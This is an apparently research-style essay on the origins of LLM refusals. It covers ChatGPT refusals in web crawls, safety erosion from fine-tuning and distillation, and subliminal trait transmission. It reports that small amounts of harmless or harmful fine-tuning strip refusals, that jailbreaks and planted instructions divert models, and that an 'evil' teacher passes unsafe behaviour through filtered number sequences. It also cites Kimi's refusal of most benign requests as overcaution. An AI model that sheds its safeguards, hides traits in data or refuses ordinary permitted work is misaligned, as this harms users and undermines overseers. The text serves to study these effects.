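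Xie and colleagues report that training on just ten safety examples made their reasoning model refuse effectively, and they suggest that this training mainly activates existing knowledge. But they trained on those examples in a separate stage, so ten refusals left in a large instruction dataset would probably have much less effect.

Refusals also come from the base model. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that the first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, refused about half of a set of harmful requests. Filtering an instruction dataset can't remove a tendency the model had before fine-tuning.

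Deleting refusals also doesn't directly train the student to comply with the requests its teacher declined. When Qi and colleagues directly trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply, 100 harmful answers were enough to undo most of its refusals.

A researcher could find out where the filtered student's remaining refusals come from by sending the same requests to the base model, in a simple format that marks the user's words and the assistant's. If both models decline a request, the refusal may well have come from pretraining. If only the student declines it, the researcher could search the filtered data for refusals of similar requests, delete those rows and train again. A further drop in refusals, larger than the variation between repeated runs, would show that the filter had missed rows that contributed to the refusals.

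## ChatGPT refusals on the web and in later training corpora

A base model has not been fine-tuned, so if it refuses harmful requests, it must have learned to do so from its pretraining corpus. Web pages make up most of such a corpus, and since late 2022 they have included ChatGPT's refusals and disclaimers, many of them published by accident. A developer who trains on recent web text therefore trains partly on ChatGPT's answers, even without intending to distil ChatGPT.

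### From the chat window to the corpus

A hypothetical seller uses a program that asks ChatGPT for product descriptions and posts each answer directly to an online shop. ChatGPT apologizes and declines to describe one product because its name includes another company's trademark, and the program publishes the refusal as the description. A crawler saves the page, the corpus builder's filters fail to remove it, and a base model trains on the refusal.

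In January 2024, shoppers found Amazon listings with ChatGPT's apologies as product names, some of which mentioned OpenAI's policies. Automated accounts on X have also posted refusals as replies to other users, apparently because nobody read the text first.

Chatbot text is better documented in journal articles. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) analysed the first 500 examples in Academ-AI, a collection of journal articles and conference papers that appear to contain undeclared chatbot text. The table shows how many had each telltale feature.

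| Feature of the text | Share of 500 examples |
|---|---|
| "I", "me" or "my", referring to the chatbot | 55.2% |
| Mention of a training cutoff or last update | 49.0% |
| "Certainly, here is" or similar | 31.8% |
| Advice to consult newer or better sources | 20.6% |
| "You", addressed to the chatbot's user | 13.8% |
| "Regenerate response", copied from a ChatGPT button | 11.6% |
| Self-identification as a language model | 8.6% |
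| Claimed lack of access to information | 8.6% |

The last two features are the closest to a refusal. In a surgical case report about a four-month-old girl, a sentence in the summary breaks off into an apology for having no access to "real-time information or patient-specific data". That example has both features, so fewer than 86 of the 500 have at least one. The examples with these features are "cannot" refusals or disclaimers, as expected, since people writing about lithium batteries or HIV seldom ask for anything a chatbot would refuse on safety grounds.

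These shares don't show how common such text is in the literature. Glynn found the examples mostly by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "as an AI language model" and "certainly, here are", then read each match and rejected those where the context explained the phrase. Different search terms would have produced a different mixture. Glynn also points out that light proofreading removes the obvious phrases, so these searches miss authors who proofread carefully.

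Once published, the text usually stays online. Journals had corrected or retracted only 15 of the 500 examples, and formal corrections came a median of 104 days after publication. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web are a standard source of pretraining text, releases a new crawl every month or two. One to three crawls could therefore have saved a typical article before its correction, and the correction doesn't change the saved copies.

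### What corpus filters let through

Developers clean crawled pages before training on them. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes this process for a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl releases. Its builders extracted the main text from each page, leaving out most menus and other layout, then applied quality rules and removed near-duplicate pages. One rule caught short lists and leftover layout text, such as "Home" and "Sign up", by rejecting pages on which very few lines end in punctuation. A refusal consists of complete, punctuated sentences, so rules like this would rarely catch it.

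Removing duplicates doesn't help much either. The method compares the five-word sequences in two pages. If the pages have similarity $s$, which runs from 0 for no shared sequences to 1 for identical sets, the probability that it identifies them as duplicates is

$$1-\left(1-s^{8}\right)^{14}$$

The chance that two pages are matched as duplicates is 92% at a similarity of 0.8 and about 0.1% at 0.3. Two shop pages with the same apology but different product details, prices and reviews could easily fall below 0.3, and both would stay. The method is good at removing copies of a whole page but can leave the same refusal on thousands of different pages.

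The same page can also enter the corpus more than once. Hugging Face first removed duplicates across all the crawls together, but models trained on the result hardly improved, so it deduplicated each crawl separately. A page that stays online for a year could therefore appear in several crawls and be kept in each.

Stricter filtering would probably remove more refusals. To filter FineWeb into a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face used Llama 3 to score a sample of pages for educational value and trained a classifier on the scores. The classifier rejected 92% of FineWeb. It would almost certainly reject a shop page whose title is a ChatGPT refusal, but it might well accept a medical article with one stray disclaimer.

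A model can learn more about when to refuse from a published refusal if the request appears with it. Instruction datasets pair each refusal with its request, but on a shop page the request is missing and the apology follows a price or a photo caption. A model trained on that page can learn ChatGPT's wording but very little about which requests ChatGPT declines. Shared conversations and forum complaints are more informative because people often quote their request along with the reply. A base model could plausibly learn more about when to refuse from a few thousand of these than from a much larger number of such shop pages.

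### Hugging Face's seven phrases

Hugging Face tested the crawls one at a time and noticed that models trained on some recent ones did unusually well on benchmarks. The researchers wondered whether text from language models was the reason. No method detects such text reliably, so they counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often uses: "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note", "rich tapestry", "intertwined", "certainly!" and "dive into". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until the 2023-14 crawl, from spring 2023, and then rose steeply.

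The timing fits ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, and the flat years before it give a baseline for how often people write these expressions. But the measure is only a proxy. People also write "delve" and "intertwined", and a news article mocking ChatGPT's style will contain several of the phrases. The measure also misses most of ChatGPT's answers, which contain none of them. The mix of sites in a crawl changes too, partly because many news outlets began blocking crawlers in 2023, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

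The proxy is an even weaker measure of refusals. Six of the seven expressions have nothing to do with declining a request. The seventh, "as a large language model", is a disclaimer, but a search for it misses the more familiar "As an AI language model". The rise in these expressions shows that ChatGPT's style was spreading across the web. Its refusals presumably spread too, but they could have grown much faster or more slowly than "delve".

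Hugging Face concluded that the extra synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help. It based this on small models with 1.8 billion parameters, each trained on 27 billion tokens, and warned that much larger training runs could give different results. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning and did not count refusals. A corpus builder who keeps whatever raises such scores has no reason to remove ChatGPT's answers, and would not notice if the resulting base model declined more requests.

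### AI text on a quarter of web pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, give a much better estimate of how much of the web was written by language models. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9–24.4%).

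They didn't rely on a list of phrases. They used two programs that detect machine-written text and corrected for the programs' errors. The basic correction is simple. If a detector flags a share $q$ of pages, catches a share $a$ of those with AI text and wrongly flags a share $b$ of the others, the true share $p$ is

$$p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 80% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 25% of all pages, the true share of AI-written pages is about 27%. The same detector would flag about 5% of pages from 2019, when almost none were AI-written. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate from pre-2022 crawls, and in a more elaborate model, the error rates could vary with language, type of site and length of text.

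The growth of AI text has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. The researchers sorted sites by centrality, meaning the number and importance of the sites that link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central group, which is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. A corpus builder who favours well-known sites would therefore collect less AI text than one who takes pages at random, but still a good deal.

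This estimate is weak evidence of how common refusals are. It counts a menu that a chatbot tidied up the same as a page that a chatbot wrote in full, and nearly all such text is ordinary prose that answers somebody's request. The study also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. GPT-4o's standard refusal has about 45 characters, so the study would have excluded a page containing only that refusal.

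Estimating the number of refusals from the 24% also requires the share of AI-text pages that include one. If that share were one in 10,000, a guess used only to illustrate the arithmetic, 24 pages in every million would contain a refusal. A crawl of 2.7 billion pages, the size of Common Crawl's April 2024 release, would then have about 65,000 such pages. That is far more than the 500 to 1,000 safety examples that changed a student's behaviour in the fine-tuning experiments of Bianchi and colleagues, but it is a much smaller share of the data, at 0.0024% of pages compared with 2–5% of training examples. Their experiments can't show whether the count or the share matters, because refusals in pretraining data are mixed with trillions of other tokens and the model then goes through further training.

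Published counts of refusal phrases in open pretraining corpora would replace the guess, but they are hard to find. FineWeb is public, so counting would be easy. A researcher could search each crawl for phrases such as "as an AI language model" and "I cannot fulfil that request", using the crawls from before ChatGPT as a baseline. It would be harder to read a sample of the matches, as Glynn did, and separate accidental refusals from quoted conversations, news stories and jokes. The researcher should also record whether the request appears on the page, because that affects whether a model could learn anything more than wording. Crawl dates would be more reliable than the dates on the pages, since 6.8% of Glynn's examples carried dates before 2022.

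### Grok and OpenAI's policy

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-known case of a model that may have picked up a refusal from the web. On 8 December 2023, shortly after Grok's wider release, a security tester posted a screenshot in which it declined a request because "it goes against OpenAI's use case policy". The Hindu reported another screenshot in which Grok told a user to contact OpenAI's support team. Some users asked whether xAI had copied OpenAI's work.

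Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, answered the next day. In a statement that The Daily Dot published, he said the web was "full of ChatGPT outputs" and xAI had accidentally picked up some of them when it trained Grok on a large amount of web data. He called the problem very rare, said it had surprised the team and promised that future versions wouldn't have it. He also said that xAI had used no OpenAI code, but a company can train a model on ChatGPT's answers without that code.

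The software developer Simon Willison doubted this explanation. In CCStartup's *Elon Musk’s new AI bot, Grok, causes stir* (2023), he noted that other models that behaved as if they were ChatGPT had usually been fine-tuned on ChatGPT's output, and he thought it more likely that Grok's instruction data contained some too.

Both accounts fit what xAI has published. The model card for Grok-1, its first version, lists two sources of training data, which are the internet up to the third quarter of 2023 and data from people xAI calls its AI Tutors. Pretraining ended in October 2023, according to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024). The web data therefore covers several months after Hugging Face's phrases began to rise, when xAI could have picked up ChatGPT text. The model card doesn't mention answers bought or collected from OpenAI. But tutors who pasted in ChatGPT's replies to save time could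 have put the same refusals into the fine-tuning data without the company's knowledge, which would be a third explanation besides accidental web contamination and deliberate distillation.

More than two years later, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk first replied that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt asked if that meant yes, Musk answered "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*, or "Partially", according to *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models* (2026), a German news agency's report published by Bernama. When asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way, Musk added that using other AIs to "validate" one's own was standard practice, which could mean testing a model and not training it.

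The testimony establishes that xAI distilled OpenAI's models to some extent at some time, but not what happened in 2023, because the exchange doesn't include a date, a version of Grok or a description of the data. xAI released several generations of Grok between the incident and the trial and could have begun distilling with any of them. Still, the admission makes Willison's explanation more plausible, because it rules out the assumption that xAI would never distill OpenAI's models. The two explanations could also both be true.

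The refusal alone doesn't show whether a model learned it from a web page or a purchased dataset, because a sentence from ChatGPT is the same in both.

In March 2024, xAI published the weights of Grok-1 from the end of pretraining, before any fine-tuning for dialogue. Anyone with enough computing power could give this base model requests in a simple chat format and count how often it cites OpenAI's policy. If it occasionally does, web text was enough to cause the behaviour. If it never does in many thousands of attempts, the fine-tuning data is the more likely source. The test would not show whether the use of ChatGPT answers was intentional, because a developer can also add collected answers to a pretraining corpus.

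### Base models that refuse

If stray refusals on the web affect base models, newer base models should refuse the way ChatGPT does and older ones should not. In September 2024, three researchers tested part of this prediction. They gave 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark to three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion and the first LLaMA with 7 billion. They formatted each instruction as a user's message to an assistant and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

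On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions, and the chat models built on them refused 90%. Fine-tuning therefore does not have to create refusal from nothing.

LLaMA refused about half of the instructions, although its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals tended to be short and blunt, and some were statements that it didn't understand the request or know how to do it. Vicuna, a student of ChatGPT built on LLaMA, wrote long, moralising explanations. The Qwen and Gemma base models, which date from after ChatGPT's release, often refused in the style of a chat model. They also differed from LLaMA internally, since suppressing the refusal direction nearly stopped them from refusing but didn't work on LLaMA.

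This roughly fits the idea that ChatGPT's text changed the wording of refusals in later base models more than their frequency. But LLaMA is only one model, and an older, weaker one that sometimes just repeated the instruction. The 48% also depends on the format of the prompt. The researchers warned against reading much into the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably.

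### Where the base models' refusals come from

Readers who commented on the experiment offered several explanations that don't involve ChatGPT. One was that the newer "base models" were not trained only on web text. Alibaba reported that the pretraining data for Qwen2, the generation after the model in the experiment, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. If Qwen 1.5 had similar data, its base model had in effect already gone through some supervised fine-tuning. The experiment gives this some support, because the Qwen base model handled the format of Alibaba's chat models well, while Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given the format of Google's. Any refusals in that instruction data would have reached the base model directly, without first being published on the web. Some developers now add refusals to pretraining data on purpose.

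Another suggestion was that filtering produces refusals. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining data to reduce unwanted or unsafe utterances. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 harmful requests in unfiltered text receive 10 refusals, 30 helpful replies and 60 other responses. If a filter deletes 24 of the helpful replies and nothing else, only 6 remain, and refusals rise from 10% to 13% of all responses. A model trained on the filtered text should be less likely to help, even though the filter added no refusals. This mechanism is plausible for Gemma, though nobody in the discussion had compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one.

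Neither explanation works well for LLaMA, so the reader who had proposed filtering withdrew it as the main cause. The reader still thought that filtering and ChatGPT's text could together explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

Ordinary human writing is the best explanation for refusals by older models. One of the researchers came to think that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are very common on the internet. That would explain LLaMA's claims of inability, which look more like a forum user admitting they don't have the answer than a safety policy. It also fits Qi and colleagues' finding that the Llama 2 base model gave no harmful answer to nearly a third of harmful requests, although its training text ended before ChatGPT's release.

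How the prompt describes the speaker also affects refusals. One of the researchers later tried Pythia, an older base model with public training data, and it refused only 13% of harmful requests when the prompt simply labeled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt began with Vicuna's standard introduction, which describes a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", Pythia refused all of them, often by claiming it was unable to help. The introduction contains no refusals or safety rules. Pythia seems to have predicted how a polite assistant would reply, and a commenter suggested that a base model would predict far fewer scruples from a "henchman". The 100% figure still needs a comparison with harmless requests, because a weak model that answers everything with "I'm sorry, I don't understand" would get the same score.

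ChatGPT's text could strengthen this effect in later models. Before 2022, descriptions of AI assistants came mostly from fiction, product pages and a few research transcripts. The web now has many real answers from assistants, including refusals, so a base model has much more evidence of how text labelled "assistant" usually continues. Hugging Face trained 192 small models, two on each crawl from 2013 onwards. Sending the same harmful and harmless requests to similar models would show whether refusals, and ChatGPT's phrases in them, became more common in models trained on crawls after spring 2023. Models as small as Hugging Face's might mostly write nonsense, so the test would probably need larger ones.

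## Training on answers that contain no refusals

A base model may pick up some refusals from the web, but fine-tuning it on a teacher's answers to ordinary questions adds none. If every question is about programming, even a very cautious teacher answers them all, so the dataset has as few refusals as if the developer had deleted them on purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers on a huge scale, and warned that models built this way lack safeguards.

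### What ordinary answers teach about refusing

Let $R$ again stand for the set of all refusals. If the teacher's answer $y$ to a question $x$ isn't a refusal, the student's loss on it has two parts:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\log\bigl(1-\pi_\theta(R \mid x)\bigr) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{not } R)$$

The first part of the loss depends only on how likely the student is to refuse the question. It is about 0.69 for a student that would refuse half the time, 0.01 for one that would refuse 1% of the time, and zero for one that would never refuse. Training on an ordinary answer therefore never rewards refusing, and it penalises the student for any chance that it would have refused that question.

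The loss has no term for requests outside the dataset. If two teachers answered programming questions identically but only one would refuse to help build a weapon, their programming datasets would be the same, and a student couldn't learn from them which teacher it had. Real teachers differ in small ways even on harmless questions, and a student can sometimes pick up a trait from text that doesn't display it. But in Tang and Yen's experiment, students' refusals didn't consistently match their teacher's.

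Base models usually refuse few harmful requests, and training them on ordinary answers doesn't teach them to refuse more. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the refusal rate of base models near 0%, although the 2024 test with chat-style prompts found far more refusals. After Bianchi and colleagues trained a LLaMA model without safety examples, it gave unsafe answers to most malicious instructions.

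A student that already has safety training can lose some of it. It seldom refuses harmless questions, so the training loss on the opening words of its answers is close to zero. But the same parameters produce the opening words of every answer, so training that makes the student quicker to help with recipes and spreadsheets can also make it quicker to help with a burglary. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, found that a student trained only on a medical model's harmless answers copied its medical ability but not its safety behaviour, and became less safe than it was before this training.

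### How harmless fine-tuning erodes refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that safety-trained chat models complied with more harmful requests after being fine-tuned on ordinary instruction datasets. Fine-tuning on harmful examples increased compliance further.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the effect in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They distilled on ordinary tasks, fine-tuning each model on 100 or 5,000 rows of Alpaca. They trained either all of the model's weights or, using LoRA, a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows how often the models answered harmful requests and how they scored on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

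| Model and method | Harmful answers: before / 100 rows / 5,000 rows | MMLU: before / 100 rows / 5,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% / 75.4% / 71.2% | 68.6 / 55.0 / 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% / 2.4% / 44.8% | 68.6 / 68.2 / 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% / 63.6% / 57.9% | 74.3 / 69.7 / 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% / 4.5% / 9.1% | 74.3 / 74.2 / 71.7 |

Alpaca contains so few refusals that a random sample of 100 rows would probably have none. Who wrote the answers doesn't seem to matter much, because training on 100 rows of Dolly, which people wrote, raised the rate of harmful answers to 66.9% in Llama and 73.6% in Qwen.

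The full fine-tuning damaged much more than Llama's refusals. After 5,000 rows, Llama scored 28 on a test where guessing earns 25. A developer who wanted a useful model would train more gently and would probably lose less safety, as the LoRA results suggest. However, after 100 rows Qwen went from answering 7% of harmful requests to answering 64%, while losing less than five points on MMLU. A model can evidently lose many of its refusals and keep most of its knowledge.

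Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of refusals on a few unusual examples whose gradients work against refusing. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca's rows and training Llama on the 100 that conflicted least with refusing. Harmful answers rose to 52.7% with one ranking method and 66.7% with another, compared with 76.2% for random rows. Careful selection therefore helps somewhat, but ordinary rows are enough to weaken refusals.

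The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues measured, at each layer, how strongly a model's activations favoured words that open a refusal over words that open a helpful answer. In the eroded model, the refusal words still gained strength from layer to layer, but the helpful openings gained more. Copying the last layer's activation from the safe model into the eroded one removed 97% of the difference between the two models. This result is less informative than it sounds, because a model computes its next word directly from that activation, so copying it was almost bound to bring back the refusal.

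The repair experiments are better evidence. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 ordinary rows, and 50 were enough in those fine-tuned on 5,000. Without any further training, starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version of Llama that the researchers had first trained on about 10,000 safety examples, with refusals written by GPT-4o.

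That version also directly tests how durable copied refusals are. It gave no harmful answers on this benchmark until ordinary fine-tuning on a hundred Alpaca rows raised its rate of harmful answers to 59.6%. Training on thousands of refusals from another model had therefore given it only modest protection.

### Anthropic's accusation of February 2026

Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and the companies allegedly bought access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts.

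The evidence for this accusation consists of IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. Anthropic says that the metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check most of this, but it is the right kind of evidence because it concerns who collected the answers.

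Some of the traffic was about subjects other than coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek's accounts allegedly asked Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks these were meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to teach its models a different kind of restraint from Anthropic's.

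The statement also makes a causal claim, that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, but it includes no safety test of any such model. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article that argues for sanctions, makes the milder claim that guardrails "do not necessarily transfer". By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) also made a milder claim, that distillation lets developers copy capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards". That wording no longer implies that copying removes safeguards, because it could also be true of a developer that gains dangerous capabilities faster than it does safety work.

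### Later accusations and the replies

In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that he presented no evidence that Kimi K3 was trained on Fable's answers. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the allegation about Kimi K3 in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory named the three companies from February along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai.

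The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was out by then, and DeepSeek had already released the original R1 in January. Anthropic's own figures also rose. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and more than 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek.

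The three companies don't appear to have replied officially to the February statement. The closest thing to a reply was a July post on X by Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Xian pointed out that Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The short gap is a good argument against the idea that Fable's output was the basis of the whole model. It doesn't rule out a last round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, which takes far less time than pretraining, and it isn't relevant to the earlier exchanges with older Claude models.

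China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory's allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Several AI experts whom Shen quotes objected that a model's output isn't copyrighted. These replies concern whether the accusation is true or the conduct was wrong, not whether the resulting models are safe.

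### Safety tests of the companies' models

The best evidence for Anthropic's warning comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals), the most secure of the three responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Instructions planted by an attacker also diverted DeepSeek agents about 12 times as often as American ones.

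The other companies' models don't all follow this pattern. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on requests about biological research. It includes 15 that a model should refuse, because they concern high-risk organisms and have no defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose. Each model got every request five times. The *RefusalBench* site publishes refusal rates for benign requests and a score called Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on the dangerous requests minus the rate on the benign ones. The middle column shows the approximate refusal rate on the dangerous requests, calculated by adding the benign rate to Youden's J.

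| Model | Refused: dangerous requests | Refused: benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 91% |
| Z.ai's GLM-5 | 73% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72% | 6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 9% | 0% |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1% | 0% |

Kimi also refused nine in ten harmless requests, so its caution is hardly a well-designed safeguard. But one wouldn't expect such caution from a model that had lost its safeguards through distillation. It isn't known whether Moonshot trained Kimi to refuse these requests or whether the refusals came from a teacher model.

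CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards of the American models they also tested, to measure those models' full ability, so the evaluation can't show whether Kimi was more willing to attempt such tasks than those models normally are.

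These comparisons can also confuse models with the systems around them. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of American models that had their developers' filters running. When a separate classifier blocks a request to Claude, a student model can't learn that protection from Claude's answers, because the classifier isn't part of the model that writes them.

### Did distillation cause the weak safeguards?

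A simpler explanation for DeepSeek's results is that its developers did too little safety training of their own, or covered too few subjects in it. The bottom three models in the table refused almost as little as DeepSeek's, and they come from companies that neither Anthropic nor the US agencies accuse of illicit distillation. A model can therefore have weak safeguards without it.

The same is true of models that work as agents. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, carried out 70% of directly harmful tasks. It resisted openly malicious code requests fairly well but helped with credential theft and similar tasks when they sounded like legitimate work. GLM-5.2 behaves much the same way on hacking tasks, so this pattern can't be used to identify models distilled from Claude.

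The amounts of data also count against a simple causal explanation. In Anthropic's February counts, MiniMax and Moonshot had far more exchanges than DeepSeek, yet their models refused far more of the dangerous biology requests. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers three companies and nobody outside them knows which models were trained on the answers. The 2026 comparison of R1's students with ordinary models is also of limited use, because at least two of the students had started from different models.

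Distillation could still have contributed. The experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that a model would lose some of its refusals if a company gave it safety training and then fine-tuned it on millions of Claude's coding answers. But they also suggest that the loss is easy to repair, at least on a standard benchmark. A company that publishes a model with weak refusals has either not tested for the loss or not thought it worth fixing, and both are decisions about its own safety work.

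These developers may also be more willing to restrict their models on subjects that matter to their government. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and found that its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. Some of that agreement could come from Chinese pretraining text, so the result doesn't prove deliberate training.

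A direct test would compare two versions of the same model, one with Claude's answers in its training data and one without, both given the same safety training. Only the companies could run this test on their own models. Without it, the evidence supports the claim that ordinary answers don't supply safeguards, but not the claim that distillation is why these models lack them.

A teacher's refusals could even make a student less dangerous. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at hacking because it learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. The training data would then lack anything Claude blocks, making the student less able to do it but no less willing. In the July evaluation, Kimi K3 took full control of its target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in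 about 20. That gap fits the suggestion, but Kimi K3 could also just be a weaker model. Any protection would be limited, since Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

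## Traits passed on through data that does not show them

If researchers tell a language model to love owls and have it write lists of numbers, another copy of the model can come to prefer owls after training only on those numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. If refusals passed between models this way, a student could pick up Claude's caution from its answers to programming questions, and deleting ChatGPT's refusals from a dataset would not fully remove their effect.

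### The number experiments

The teacher is usually an ordinary chat model with a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, which tells the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. Researchers ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers, and a program discards any reply containing anything else. They then fine-tune a second copy of the same model on the remaining sequences, without the owl prompt, and ask this copy for its favourite animal in many wordings.

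In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this with 10,000 sequences and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before this training, the model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. Students of a teacher that favored wolves named it in up to 50.4% of answers when they trained and answered under Qwen's default system prompt, and in up to 97.9% when the prompt called the model ChatGPT instead.

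Teachers can also pass on harmful traits this way. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Cloud's team took teachers that gave malicious answers, had them write number sequences, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the filtered sequences still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers.

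Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, ran a similar experiment with a teacher whose system prompt told it to be evil. They asked each student 300 questions and had language models judge the answers. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt, gave unsafe answers 2.0% of the time. A student trained on 10,000 of the evil teacher's number sequences did so 10.7% of the time, and one trained on 40,000 did so 33.7% of the time. Human annotators gave slightly higher figures. When a user asked how to make a quick buck, the control student suggested selling unused things online, while the students trained on more of the evil teacher's numbers suggested scams.

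Fine-tuning on thousands of number sequences could damage a model's behaviour whoever wrote them, but judging by the control student, it didn't here. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested to Scientific American that the filtering might have left meaningful references to the trait in the data. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at telling which ones go with which trait.

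Cloud's team found that the effect needed a teacher and student built on the same, or a very similar, base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when the trait was a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same starting weights from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the ordinary Qwen model's answers, scored 26.6%. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano did not improve after training on the letter-counting teacher's answers, scoring 9.5% against 9.8% before. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

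### Why the starting weights matter

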